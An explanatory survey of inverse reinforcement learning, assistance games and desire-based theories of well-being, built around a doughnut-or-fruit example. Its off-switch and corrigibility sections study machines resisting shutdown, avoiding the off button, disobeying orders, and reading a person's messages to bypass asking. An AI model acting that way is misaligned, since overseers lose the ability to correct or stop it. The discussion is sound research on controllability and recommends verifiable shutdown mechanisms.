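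Skalse and Abate object that several rewards usually fit equally well, and that Hong and colleagues leave it unclear when log-concavity holds. They also criticise comparing rewards by their squared difference, which treats 0.01 and −0.01 as very close even though they lead to opposite actions. The results are compatible, because Skalse and Abate allow for every conceivable reward and report the worst case. Hong and colleagues' more hopeful theorem is a better guide when a designer needs to estimate only one or two numbers, such as the weight a driver puts on hills. Skalse and Abate's warning is more relevant to a neural network that can represent almost any reward.

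The doughnut example has only one unknown number. If D = 2, the considered advantage is 0.39, and the Boltzmann rule predicts that the worker would take the doughnut on 60% of mornings. The worker takes it on 80%, so the divergence is 0.10. The program infers an advantage of 1.39 instead of 0.39, so the squared error is 1. If D = 4, the rule predicts 35%, the divergence is 0.42 and the squared error is 4. The squared error grows roughly in proportion to the divergence, but by D = 4 it is large enough that the machine brings the wrong item.

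Hong and colleagues tested the theory with simulated biases and with recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The program had to infer where the pad was, and its error shrank steadily as the researchers moved its model of the players from near-perfect play towards the way people really played. This is encouraging, but the program had only one number to infer, and the most accurate model was a copy of the players' own behaviour. A program watching someone at home would have no such copy to match to a known goal.

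### How a bias can reveal a preference

A known bias can even make a reward easier to infer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including present bias, undue optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They used simulations partly because researchers cannot assign a bias to a real person.

In a driving simulation, the program had to work out which of four rewards a driver had, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whichever reward they had, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about it. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead overtook by leaving the road if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. With the correct model of the driver, the program typically gave the true reward a probability of about 50% when the driver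 planned three steps ahead. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the figure was 25%, no better than guessing.

The pattern was similar in 20 small, randomly generated environments. Seven of the eight irrationalities, at the right strength, let the program infer the reward more accurately than perfectly rational behaviour did.

These benefits depend on modelling the bias correctly. When Chan and colleagues used the Boltzmann rule for demonstrators with other biases, the results were sometimes worse than if the program had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted walker may head for a small nearby reward without noticing a larger one further off. A program using the Boltzmann rule would then infer that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one. In many cases, a model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better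 than the Boltzmann rule. So a designer may not need to measure exactly how short-sighted someone is, as long as short-sightedness is the right bias to model.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to real people. The Google Maps model described earlier assumes that every driver looks exactly ten steps ahead, but this paper lets the planning distance change with the situation. Its method trains several policies on one shared reward. Each policy adds up the reward over a different number of steps and uses a rough estimate for everything later, whereas exponential discounting never cuts off at a fixed step. Another network estimates how much weight to give each policy in each situation.

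They tested the method on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. The table gives the share of new choices that each method predicted correctly.

| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| IRL with varying foresight | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behaviour cloning, with no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Varying foresight clearly improved IRL's predictions, although plain copying still predicted better. It is less clear whether the inferred rewards improved. They differed from the standard method's rewards only slightly more than each method's rewards differed between training runs. The experiment therefore supports the new account of how people plan more than it supports any new conclusion about what they want.

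### Can a program learn the bias from data?

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance by training a neural network to model how the person plans. The network takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Their demonstrators were simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids with rewards on seven squares. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, present-biased, or too confident or too cautious about where their moves would take them. Each type came with and without Boltzmann noise, for a total of twelve.

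In one version, the network first learned from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, and the program then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. In another, no rewards were known, so the network started by imitating a perfect planner and then adjusted. To score each method, the researchers made the best plan for the inferred reward and measured what share of the available true reward that plan earned.

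| Method | Average over all 12 demonstrators | Naive present bias | Naive present bias with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network assumes perfect choices | 67.0% | 86.4% | 52.8% |
| Network assumes the Boltzmann rule | 79.7% | 74.4% | 77.3% |
| Network learns from known rewards | 89.5% | 91.1% | 98.5% |
| Network starts as a perfect planner, then learns | 86.4% | 87.5% | 75.8% |
| Network learns with no starting assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
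| Exact calculation, assumes near-perfect choices | 71.9% | 96.1% | 47.7% |

On average, learning the bias worked better than either standard assumption. But neural networks plan only approximately, and this lowered their scores. For present-biased demonstrators without noise, an exact calculation that ignored the bias scored 96.1%, higher than any of the networks. The exact calculation did badly once the demonstrators' choices were noisy.

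The network with no starting assumption failed almost completely, as one would expect from an argument the AI researcher Paul Christiano made in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He argued that inferring a person's goals remains difficult even with unlimited data and computing power. More data can improve predictions of what the person will do, including their mistakes, but it doesn't show which actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann later proved a formal version of this point.

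The results also show that a network can be better at predicting what demonstrators do and much worse for inferring what they want. With perfect demonstrators, the network without a starting assumption predicted 72.4% of moves on new maps, compared with 63.6% for the one that started as a perfect planner. But acting on the rewards inferred with the first network earned 2.6% of the available reward, compared with 88.5% for the second.

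The best reply to Christiano is that a program can treat some ways of planning as more plausible than others. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assume either that the person is reasonably good at those tasks or that the goal is known for some of them. With these assumptions, a program could learn the bias in their simulations.

A similar task for the office worker might be ordering breakfast the evening before. The taste and the later cost are then both in the future, so a present-biased worker gives each half weight, and the doughnut's advantage is 0.5 × (1.39 − 0.5D). The worker would order a doughnut 67% of the time if D = 0, 55% if D = 2 and 42% if D = 4. With enough evening orders, the program could distinguish these three workers, although they behave identically in the morning.

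This works only if the worker weighs things the same way in the evening as in the morning. Shah and colleagues call their version of this assumption strong, because people probably have different biases in different tasks. Alternatively, someone who orders fruit in the evening and takes doughnuts in the morning may want different things at different times of day, in which case neither choice is a mistake.

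*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) avoids describing the bias. Its method requires only a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible result. It discards any reward under which a demonstrator would have fallen further short than their limit allows. Each additional demonstrator can rule out more rewards but cannot restore any. If the demonstrators cover enough different behaviour, the remaining rewards can identify the best policy even when no demonstrator comes close to following it. But this guarantee holds only if the limits are correct.

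In the worker's case, the designer's choice of limit can determine which preference the machine infers. If the worker values fruit at 1 and doughnuts at 0, taking the doughnut on 80% of mornings loses 0.8 a day. If the values are the other way round, the loss is 0.2. Suppose the designer assumes that the worker loses at most 0.5 a day. That rules out the first possibility, so the machine brings doughnuts. If the designer sets the limit at 0.9 instead, both possibilities remain.

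## When should a machine ask, and when should it act on its guess?

If a machine cannot tell from the worker's record whether to bring doughnuts or fruit, it can ask. Standard IRL gives it no reason to do so, because the program simply infers a reward function and acts on it. Stuart Russell, whose 1998 abstract brought the inverse problem into computer science, has proposed a design in which asking questions and accepting correction follow from the machine's own goal. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, bases the design on three principles from the 2019 book *Human Compatible*:

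- The machine's only goal is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
- At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
- Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The second principle departs most from ordinary engineering, in which a designer writes down an objective and the machine treats it as final. In slides from the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell calls such machines intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives, but he would rather have beneficial machines, whose actions can be expected to achieve our objectives.

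### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues formalized this idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Their model, which later papers usually call an assistance game, is a Markov decision process with two players, a person and a machine. The states S and the discount factor γ work as before, and the other parts are:
- A_H and A_M, the actions available to the person and the machine
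- T(s′|s, a_H, a_M), the probability of each next state given both players' actions and the current state
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters θ, which describe what the person wants
- R(s, a_H, a_M; θ), the reward, which is the same for both players
- P₀(s₀, θ), the probability of each combination of starting state and θ.

The person and the machine both know P₀, but only the person knows θ. At each step they see the state, act, and see what the other did. The best pair of policies maximises the expected total of γᵗ R(sₜ, a_H, a_M; θ).

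This differs from standard IRL in two ways. First, the machine doesn't adopt the person's reward function as its own. If it watches someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring that person coffee, not to seek coffee for itself. Second, the person knows that the machine is learning, which can change how the person should behave.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a person and a machine making office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items, then the machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

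Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Someone working alone would make two staples. A machine that expects people to act as if they were working alone would infer that θ is somewhere between 0 and 0.5, plan for the average of 0.25, and make 90 staples. If the person makes one of each instead, the machine infers that the two are equally valuable.

| The person makes | Value of the person's items | The machine makes | Value of the machine's items | Total |
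|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gains 4.10 by giving up 0.02. Under the best strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, although someone working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

The same thing happened in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the machine learned little about anywhere else. When the demonstrator was trying to teach, they visited other good spots too, and the machine performed better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach like this. That would violate an assumption of most IRL methods, that the demonstrator behaves as if nobody were learning from them.

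Finding the best pair of policies is hard because the machine has to plan for every θ it considers possible and for what each action might reveal. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the person be perfectly rational. In their solutions, too, the person taught and the machine interpreted the person's actions as teaching.

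The model assumes that a true θ exists. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether the person has one. If someone's values cannot all be measured on one scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, then no number of questions will reveal a true θ. The objection is weaker for choosing a snack than for choosing between a career and a family.

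### The off-switch game

An assistance game can also give a machine a reason to let people stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues consider a machine that can act at once, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the machine is thinking of replacing the worker's usual doughnut with fruit. From what it has seen, it estimates that the change is worth +2 to the worker with probability 0.7 and −3 with probability 0.3. Its options are worth:

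- Replace the doughnut at once: 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5
- Do nothing: 0
- Ask a worker who never errs: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4

Asking is better than acting by 0.9, the expected harm that the worker's refusals prevent. *The Off-Switch Game* proves that with a perfectly rational person, asking is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. But the person's decision has to depend on whether the action is good. If the worker answered by tossing a coin, asking would be worth only 0.25, and the machine would do better to act.

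Real workers fall somewhere in between. If the worker gives the wrong answer with probability e, then

value of asking = 0.7 × (1 − e) × 2 − 0.3 × e × 3 = 1.4 − 2.3e

This drops below 0.5, the value of acting at once, when e is above about 0.39. Past that point the machine does better, by its own estimate, not to ask. The threshold also depends on how sure the machine is:

| Probability that fruit is better | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a worker who never errs | Error rate above which acting is better |
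|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.20 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 39% |
| 0.9 | 1.50 | 1.80 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 1.95 | 1.98 | 1.5% |

The machine defers less as its uncertainty falls or as it loses trust in the worker's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

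A designer can't avoid this by making the machine less certain than the evidence warrants. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.99, but the designer sets it to 0.7 so that the machine will ask. If the worker errs one time in ten, then at 0.99 asking is worth 1.78 and acting 1.95, so each question leaves the worker 0.17 worse off. The loss grows when the machine has more actions to choose from. The calculation also leaves out the burden of being interrupted, which may outweigh the benefit of even a correct answer, since a question at 0.99 can gain at most 0.03.

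People may also err more in one direction than the other. A worker who is easily tempted might never accept fruit by mistake, but refuse it on 80% of the mornings when it would be better. Asking is then worth only 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28, so the machine would bring the fruit without asking. The calculation doesn't settle whether the machine has any right to do so. It also relies on the machine's estimate of how often the worker errs, which is hard to learn from behaviour. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the person's errors as hidden information alongside their tastes, but initially assumes that the person and the machine both know how such errors are distributed.

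### When the machine's model is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a machine that receives a series of orders and decides whether to follow each one. The machine uses the orders as evidence of what the person wants. If its model of the person is correct, on average it does at least as well as a machine that always obeys, and it does better unless the person is perfectly rational. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. The more mistakes someone makes, the more they eventually gain from such a machine, though the machine also takes longer to learn what they want.

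These gains can turn into losses if the machine's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose the worker orders two doughnuts because a visitor is coming. A machine that considers only taste and sugar may treat the order as a mistake. In simulations, machines with missing features disobeyed too often, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed. Machines with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than machines that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

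They also suggest a test for missing features. The machine obeys the first ten orders whatever it infers, and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had received no others. A machine that picks the reward under which the order is most probable should nearly always pass, since some reward usually makes a single order the best choice. If it often fails, it is probably missing a feature, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, the test improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm otherwise.

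The test can miss some faults. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a machine that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action and always performs the bad one. Whenever the person orders the good action, the machine counts its prediction of the order as correct, so it passes the test and keeps performing the bad action.

Carey's main example is a coding error that makes a machine ignore orders to shut down. A machine can shut down, which is worth 0, take a safe action worth 1, or take a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. One machine in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates 2 + 52θ instead, which gives 2 or 54. Both values are higher than those of the other two options, so this machine chooses the risky action whatever it learns about θ, even if it is ordered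 to shut down.

In 5% of cases, the machine is faulty and θ = 1, and the person loses 50, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the person loses on average, with or without a shutdown button.

If engineers wire the button so that the machine must obey it, the person can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys, which gives an average result of 0.9. But a faulty machine may avoid situations where the person can press the button. Rewarding it for shutting down doesn't solve this, because a large enough reward makes working machines shut themselves down too. Compensating it for exactly what it would lose by shutting down isn't reliable either, because the machine will still avoid the button if doing so brings even a tiny benefit.

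Carey recommends a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for engineers to verify. The machine should also have a slight incentive to keep the module, even if other parts of its design are wrong. Carey thinks this is feasible within the assistance-game framework but doesn't provide a design.

### What if the machine has nothing left to learn?

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the machine's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources might disable its switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide. In the doughnut example, the machine would gain by doing this if the worker errs one time in ten. Asking is then worth 1.4 − 0.23 = 1.17, while finding out for certain in some other way, such as by reading the worker's messages, and acting accordingly is worth 1.4.

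*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turns this into a general objection. An uncertain machine accepts shutdown because people know something about its goal that it doesn't. It would do even better by staying switched on, learning what they know, and then pursuing the goal on its own. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no reason to defer, and if it can foresee reaching that point, it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

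Making the machine unable to learn from people doesn't help, because then it has no reason to defer to them in the first place.

A machine that stops listening to people once it is sure of its goal is harmless only if the goal is right. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a machine that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. It has a reason to listen to people until it learns that they like red. After that, their protests about the paperclips make no difference, because it was certain from the start that they wanted paperclips.

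The post reports three points from Russell's reply. He says researchers know how to build assistance games with more traditional, programmable methods, even if they don't yet know how to do it with deep learning alone. He also says a method for learning values is real progress over writing the values down, just as an algorithm for finding square roots is progress over guessing them. Finally, he maintains that the machine would still let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper. It would start from a weak prior, one that rules out little, and converge only gradually.

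Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI agreed that learning values is easier than writing them all down. But he argued that this doesn't make a machine any easier to shut down if it learns the wrong ones.

Russell's answer is convincing if the machine's prior includes the person's true preferences and its model of human behaviour is right. As the machine learns, its goal approaches the person's, so there is less need to stop it. It may still have reason to ask, though. *The Off-Switch Game* points out that even a machine that knows someone's preferences perfectly can lack a fact about the world. For example, the worker may have seen the fruit fall on the floor when the machine did not.

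MIRI's objection applies to machines with a wrong prior or a wrong model of behaviour. The results on identifiability and misspecification suggest that these errors will be common, and uncertainty about preferences doesn't protect against errors to which the machine assigns no probability. That is a strong reason to add a shutdown mechanism like Carey's, which doesn't depend on what the machine has learned.

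### Treating instructions as evidence

People can also tell a machine what they want, but their instructions may leave something out. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a machine treat a reward function written by its designer as evidence of what the designer wants. They assume that designers test their reward functions in the environments they have in mind, and tend to choose ones that work well there:

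P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average value, under the true reward, of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the designer's test environment. β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. Bayes' theorem then turns the stated reward into a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose the table holds only doughnuts and fruit, and the worker tells the machine to bring whatever is sweetest. The instruction works equally well whether or not the worker is allergic to nuts, so it provides no evidence about allergies. If a pecan pie then appears on the table, a machine that follows the instruction literally will bring it, but one that uses inverse reward design can recognise that the instruction was never meant to cover nuts.

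Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated world called Lavaland. The designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and for preferring dirt paths to grass, but forgets that lava exists. The test maps are 5% lava, but the training maps had none, so reward functions that penalise lava fit the designer's choice as well as those that don't. The robot samples several of these candidates and plans for the worst of them. It avoided lava much more often than a robot that took the stated reward literally, even when its sensors had no specific signal for lava. Both robots did worse when they relied on a program that classified every square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as a target.

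Planning for the worst also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that might be good, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot would make better use of its remaining uncertainty by asking the designer follow-up questions. In the pecan pie example, one question about allergies would be enough.

### Can assistance games scale up?

For years researchers had solved assistance games only in very small settings, typically with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from blocks in an 11 by 10 by 10 space, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correct action by either player earns them both a point, and each wrong one loses them both a point.

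An assistant trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, barely helped. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. One neural network predicts which block belongs in each position, what the person will do next, which actions are promising and how many points will follow. A search program based on AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go, uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions.

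The assistant also needs a model of the person to practise with. Models that pursued the goal almost perfectly were poor substitutes for people, and assistants trained with them performed worst. One such model, which resembled a Boltzmann-rational builder, finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a model that combined planning with imitation of five people in 18 recorded sessions, and it finished 26% in that time.

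The researchers compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. One predicted what the builder would do next, much as a code-completion tool does. The other was the same program after further training on recordings of an expert human assistant, a step similar to the supervised fine-tuning of language models. All three worked with the same simulated builder on houses they had not seen in training.

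| Assistant | House completed | Builder's block actions | House built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three assistants, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections, often removing the remaining wrong blocks after someone removed one or two.

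This is good evidence that the computation can scale well beyond toy problems. It is weaker evidence that assistance games are better than current ways of training language models, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not include a full version of RLHF, which is hard to apply to the Minecraft task. The participants could also see a blueprint of the house, so they knew exactly what they wanted and could recognise every mistake, unlike someone asking for help with a career or a diet.

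*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a different way to reduce computation. It identifies a class of assistance games in which the person's first action can reveal the goal, provided that the person chooses it to be informative and the machine interprets it that way. The rest of the game is then easy to solve exactly. Standard inference can fail to identify the goal in these games because some actions serve several goals equally well. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only on a simple block-building task, so we don't yet know whether it works on problems as large as the Minecraft one.

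Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how to train a language model this way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk with it over several turns, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions when the task was unclear, and less reason to deceive the user, since the judge would be given the real task. For a coding assistant, the hidden task could be a set of tests that the program must pass.

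## Is a person better off when their desires are fulfilled?

Suppose a machine has correctly inferred the office worker's reward function and every morning brings exactly what the worker wants. Whether that is good for the worker depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, which philosophers call well-being. Well-being is different from moral goodness, since someone who gives a week's pay to charity may be doing the right thing without being better off for it.

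### Three theories of well-being

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, divides theories of well-being into three kinds, a division that has since become standard.

Hedonists believe that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. This view is attractive because it is hard to see how anything could benefit a person who never enjoys it. The usual objection is a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), who imagined a machine that gives people any experiences they like. Someone plugged into it might believe they are writing a great novel while writing nothing. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a mistake, and many people agree, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. Later scholarship, reviewed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, has undermined some of the traditional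 confidence in this argument.

In desire-satisfaction theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. Nozick's would-be novelist wants to write a novel, not just feel as if they are writing one, so the experience machine leaves that desire unfulfilled. The theory also ties a person's good to what that person cares about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, economists adopted it for the more practical reason that pleasure is hard to measure, whereas choices can reveal preferences.

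According to objective-list theories, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. This explains why deception could be bad even for someone who doesn't mind it. Critics find these theories elitist because they imply that people can benefit from things they neither want nor enjoy. One response is a hybrid theory, in which friendship benefits people only if they want or enjoy it.

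IRL has most in common with desire-satisfaction theory, because both start from what a person pursues. A hedonist would ask how much the worker enjoys the doughnut and the afternoon that follows. An objective-list theorist might count health as part of the worker's well-being even if the worker never thinks about it.

### Desires based on mistakes

In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood (2014) imagines someone who longs for a slice of cherry pie but doesn't know they have developed a severe allergy to cherries. Eating the pie would fulfil the desire and make them ill.

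Heathwood replies that the pie is good in itself for this person but bad overall, because being ill will frustrate many other desires, such as the desire to go for a hike. This reply keeps the theory simple, and it fits the case of a worker who enjoys the doughnut and then has a sluggish afternoon.

The more common reply is to count only what a person would want if they knew and vividly appreciated all the relevant facts. This idealised version of the theory also covers mistakes that the person never discovers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an orphan who has trained as a monk from the earliest age. He is offered work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener, but he stays because he has no idea what either life would be like. He may never regret staying, yet one of the other lives might have been better for him.

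Idealising desires creates a new difficulty, which the philosopher James Griffin illustrated with caviar. He might want caviar if he had an educated palate, but he doesn't have one, so giving him caviar now would not benefit him. Peter Railton's version of the theory avoids this by counting what the informed Griffin would want the actual Griffin to have. But an informed self might feel contempt for the ignorant one and wish him ill. Requiring the informed self to want what is good for Griffin makes the definition circular, since "good for Griffin" is what it was meant to explain.

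The idealised version also relies on desires that behaviour does not show. IRL learns from the choices people make with the knowledge they have, and no one can record the choices of a hypothetical, fully informed adviser. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) associates standard IRL with "revealed preferences", and methods that try to remove biases, such as the one Evans and colleagues developed, with "informed preferences". The bias-removing methods can correct only the errors that their designers thought to include.

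Experiments can study part of the gap. If someone tells the worker that the doughnut contains 600 calories and the worker switches to fruit, the machine has learned how one fact affects one choice. This doesn't show what the worker would want after vividly appreciating every relevant fact, and someone has to decide which facts are relevant. A further question, about paternalism, is whether the machine may act on such informed desires against the worker's actual ones.

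Even a well-informed person may want something only as a means to something else. Heathwood describes a person who wants snow in the mountains only for a skiing trip, then has to cancel the trip. When the snow falls, it does them no good. Desire theorists therefore usually count only what people want for its own sake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions tend to mix people's ends with their means, and that people's beliefs about how to reach their ends distort these functions.

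### Creating a desire in order to fulfil it

Parfit asks you to imagine being injected with an addictive drug. From then on, you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and you always have one to hand. Neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful, though going without for an hour would be very painful. You would only mildly prefer not to be addicted, because the addiction causes little trouble beyond having to carry supplies.

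Parfit calls a theory summative if it adds up fulfilled desires according to their strength and subtracts unfulfilled ones. On such a theory, the injection makes your life better because it gives you a powerful desire that is fulfilled every day. Parfit finds this implausible and proposes counting only global desires, which concern your life as a whole or a large part of it. On this view, the injection is bad for you because you would prefer a life without the addiction.

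The two ways of counting can disagree about doughnuts too. Suppose the worker wakes each morning with a desire for a doughnut of strength 3, and also has a single, lasting desire of strength 12 to give up sugar. Over ten mornings the totals are:

| What the machine brings | Morning desires | Desire to give up sugar | Summative total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doughnut every day | +30 | −12 | +18 |
| Fruit every day | −30 | +12 | −18 |

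Doughnuts are better for the worker on a summative theory, and fruit is better on a global theory, which counts only the column for giving up sugar. If the machine doubled the strength of the morning craving, the total for doughnuts would rise to 60 − 12 = 48, so on the summative theory the stronger craving would make the worker better off. These totals count the desire to give up sugar once, and if it were counted every morning, fruit would have a much higher total than doughnuts. The worker's choices don't show which way of counting is right.

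One problem with relying on global desires is that some people never form any. Heathwood also cites the objection that a person's view of their whole life shouldn't always overrule what they want at the time. Another proposal is to ignore desires that people wish they didn't have. Parfit rejects it because someone in agony wishes they didn't have the desire for the agony to stop, but fulfilling that desire would surely make them better off.

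The best reply may be that the addict doesn't want the drug in the sense that matters. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from finding it genuinely attractive. If the addict feels driven to take the drug but doesn't find it appealing, fulfilling the desire doesn't benefit them. If the addict eagerly looks forward to each dose and the drug has no side effects, Heathwood thinks the injection would be a benefit, much like introducing someone to a new hobby.

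### Desires fulfilled without the person knowing

In another of Parfit's cases, you meet a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and you strongly want them to recover. You never see the stranger again and never learn that they recovered. The simplest desire theory implies that the recovery makes your life go better, which Parfit thinks is implausible.

He considers restricting the theory to desires about your own life. Under this version, events you never learn about can still matter. A parent in exile who badly wanted to raise their children well has a worse life if the children fail because of the parent's mistakes, even if the parent never finds out. But the restriction seems to exclude too much. Some people care about their team winning as much as anything, and a victory seems good for them even though it isn't about their own lives.

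Heathwood suggests requiring awareness instead, so that the stranger's recovery benefits you only if you learn of it. This works for the team example as well as the stranger, but it implies that a spouse's affair does you no harm if you never discover it or feel its effects. Readers who find that unacceptable may prefer to say that the stranger's recovery benefits you a little even if you never learn of it.

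The case shows that a person's correct reward function may include much that has nothing to do with their own well-being. If the worker wants the last doughnut to go to a colleague, a helpful machine should probably give it to the colleague, even if the worker would have enjoyed it more. When people are unselfish, the machine has a reason to serve their preferences rather than promote their well-being.

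### Learning to want less

Desires also adapt to circumstances. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox now has everything it wants, but only because it has stopped wanting the grapes. Philosophers call the resulting preference an adaptive preference.

The economist Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting poverty often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and limit their desires to what seems possible, so measuring their satisfaction hides how deprived they are. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes Indian women who had come to accept lower pay than men, or violence at home, as part of a woman's lot. Both preferred to ask what people are actually able to do and be.

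A desire theorist can answer with Parfit's point that, when we compare lives, we should consider the preferences a person would have in each alternative as well as the ones they have now. Suppose someone would be mildly glad to have gone to a party, but very glad to have stayed at home and read *King Lear*. Then staying at home gives them the better evening, whichever they choose. By the same reasoning, if a woman is resigned to low pay but would be delighted with equal pay, equal pay is better for her. The reply works less well if she has adapted so thoroughly that she would be equally content either way.

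Adaptation is not always a loss. Children who want to be astronauts usually grow up to want something else, and few people think they are worse off for it. Elster distinguished between desires that shrink without the person noticing and desires that the person deliberately reshapes.

These differences are hard to find in a record of behaviour. A woman who is happy in her job and a woman who has given up hope of a better one may both go to work every day and never apply for another. The comparison Parfit recommends depends on how each woman would feel in a life she has never had the chance to choose.

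### The desire machine

Forrester (2024), in *The desire machine*, imagines an extreme case of adaptation, in which a minor operation makes a person want everything that happens. Nothing frustrates them and every experience is positive, but they also lose any motivation to change things and sink into "a pitiable lethargy".

If well-being consists in fulfilled desires, this person could hardly be doing better, but the operation seems to be bad for them. Nozick's machine is a weaker objection to desire theories, because it leaves people's desires for real achievements unfulfilled, whereas the desire machine fulfils every desire in the real world. *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism*, a paper published in 2017, argues instead that if Nozick's machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is a serious problem for desire theories too.

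Forrester reaches this conclusion by asking how to judge a change of desires. If we judge by the desires the person had before, almost every change looks bad, including giving up a childhood ambition, since people who stop wanting something are less likely to bring it about. If we judge by the desires they have afterwards, it is better to acquire desires that are easy to fulfil, such as wanting to take up woodworking instead of wanting to go to Mars, and the easiest are those the world has already fulfilled.

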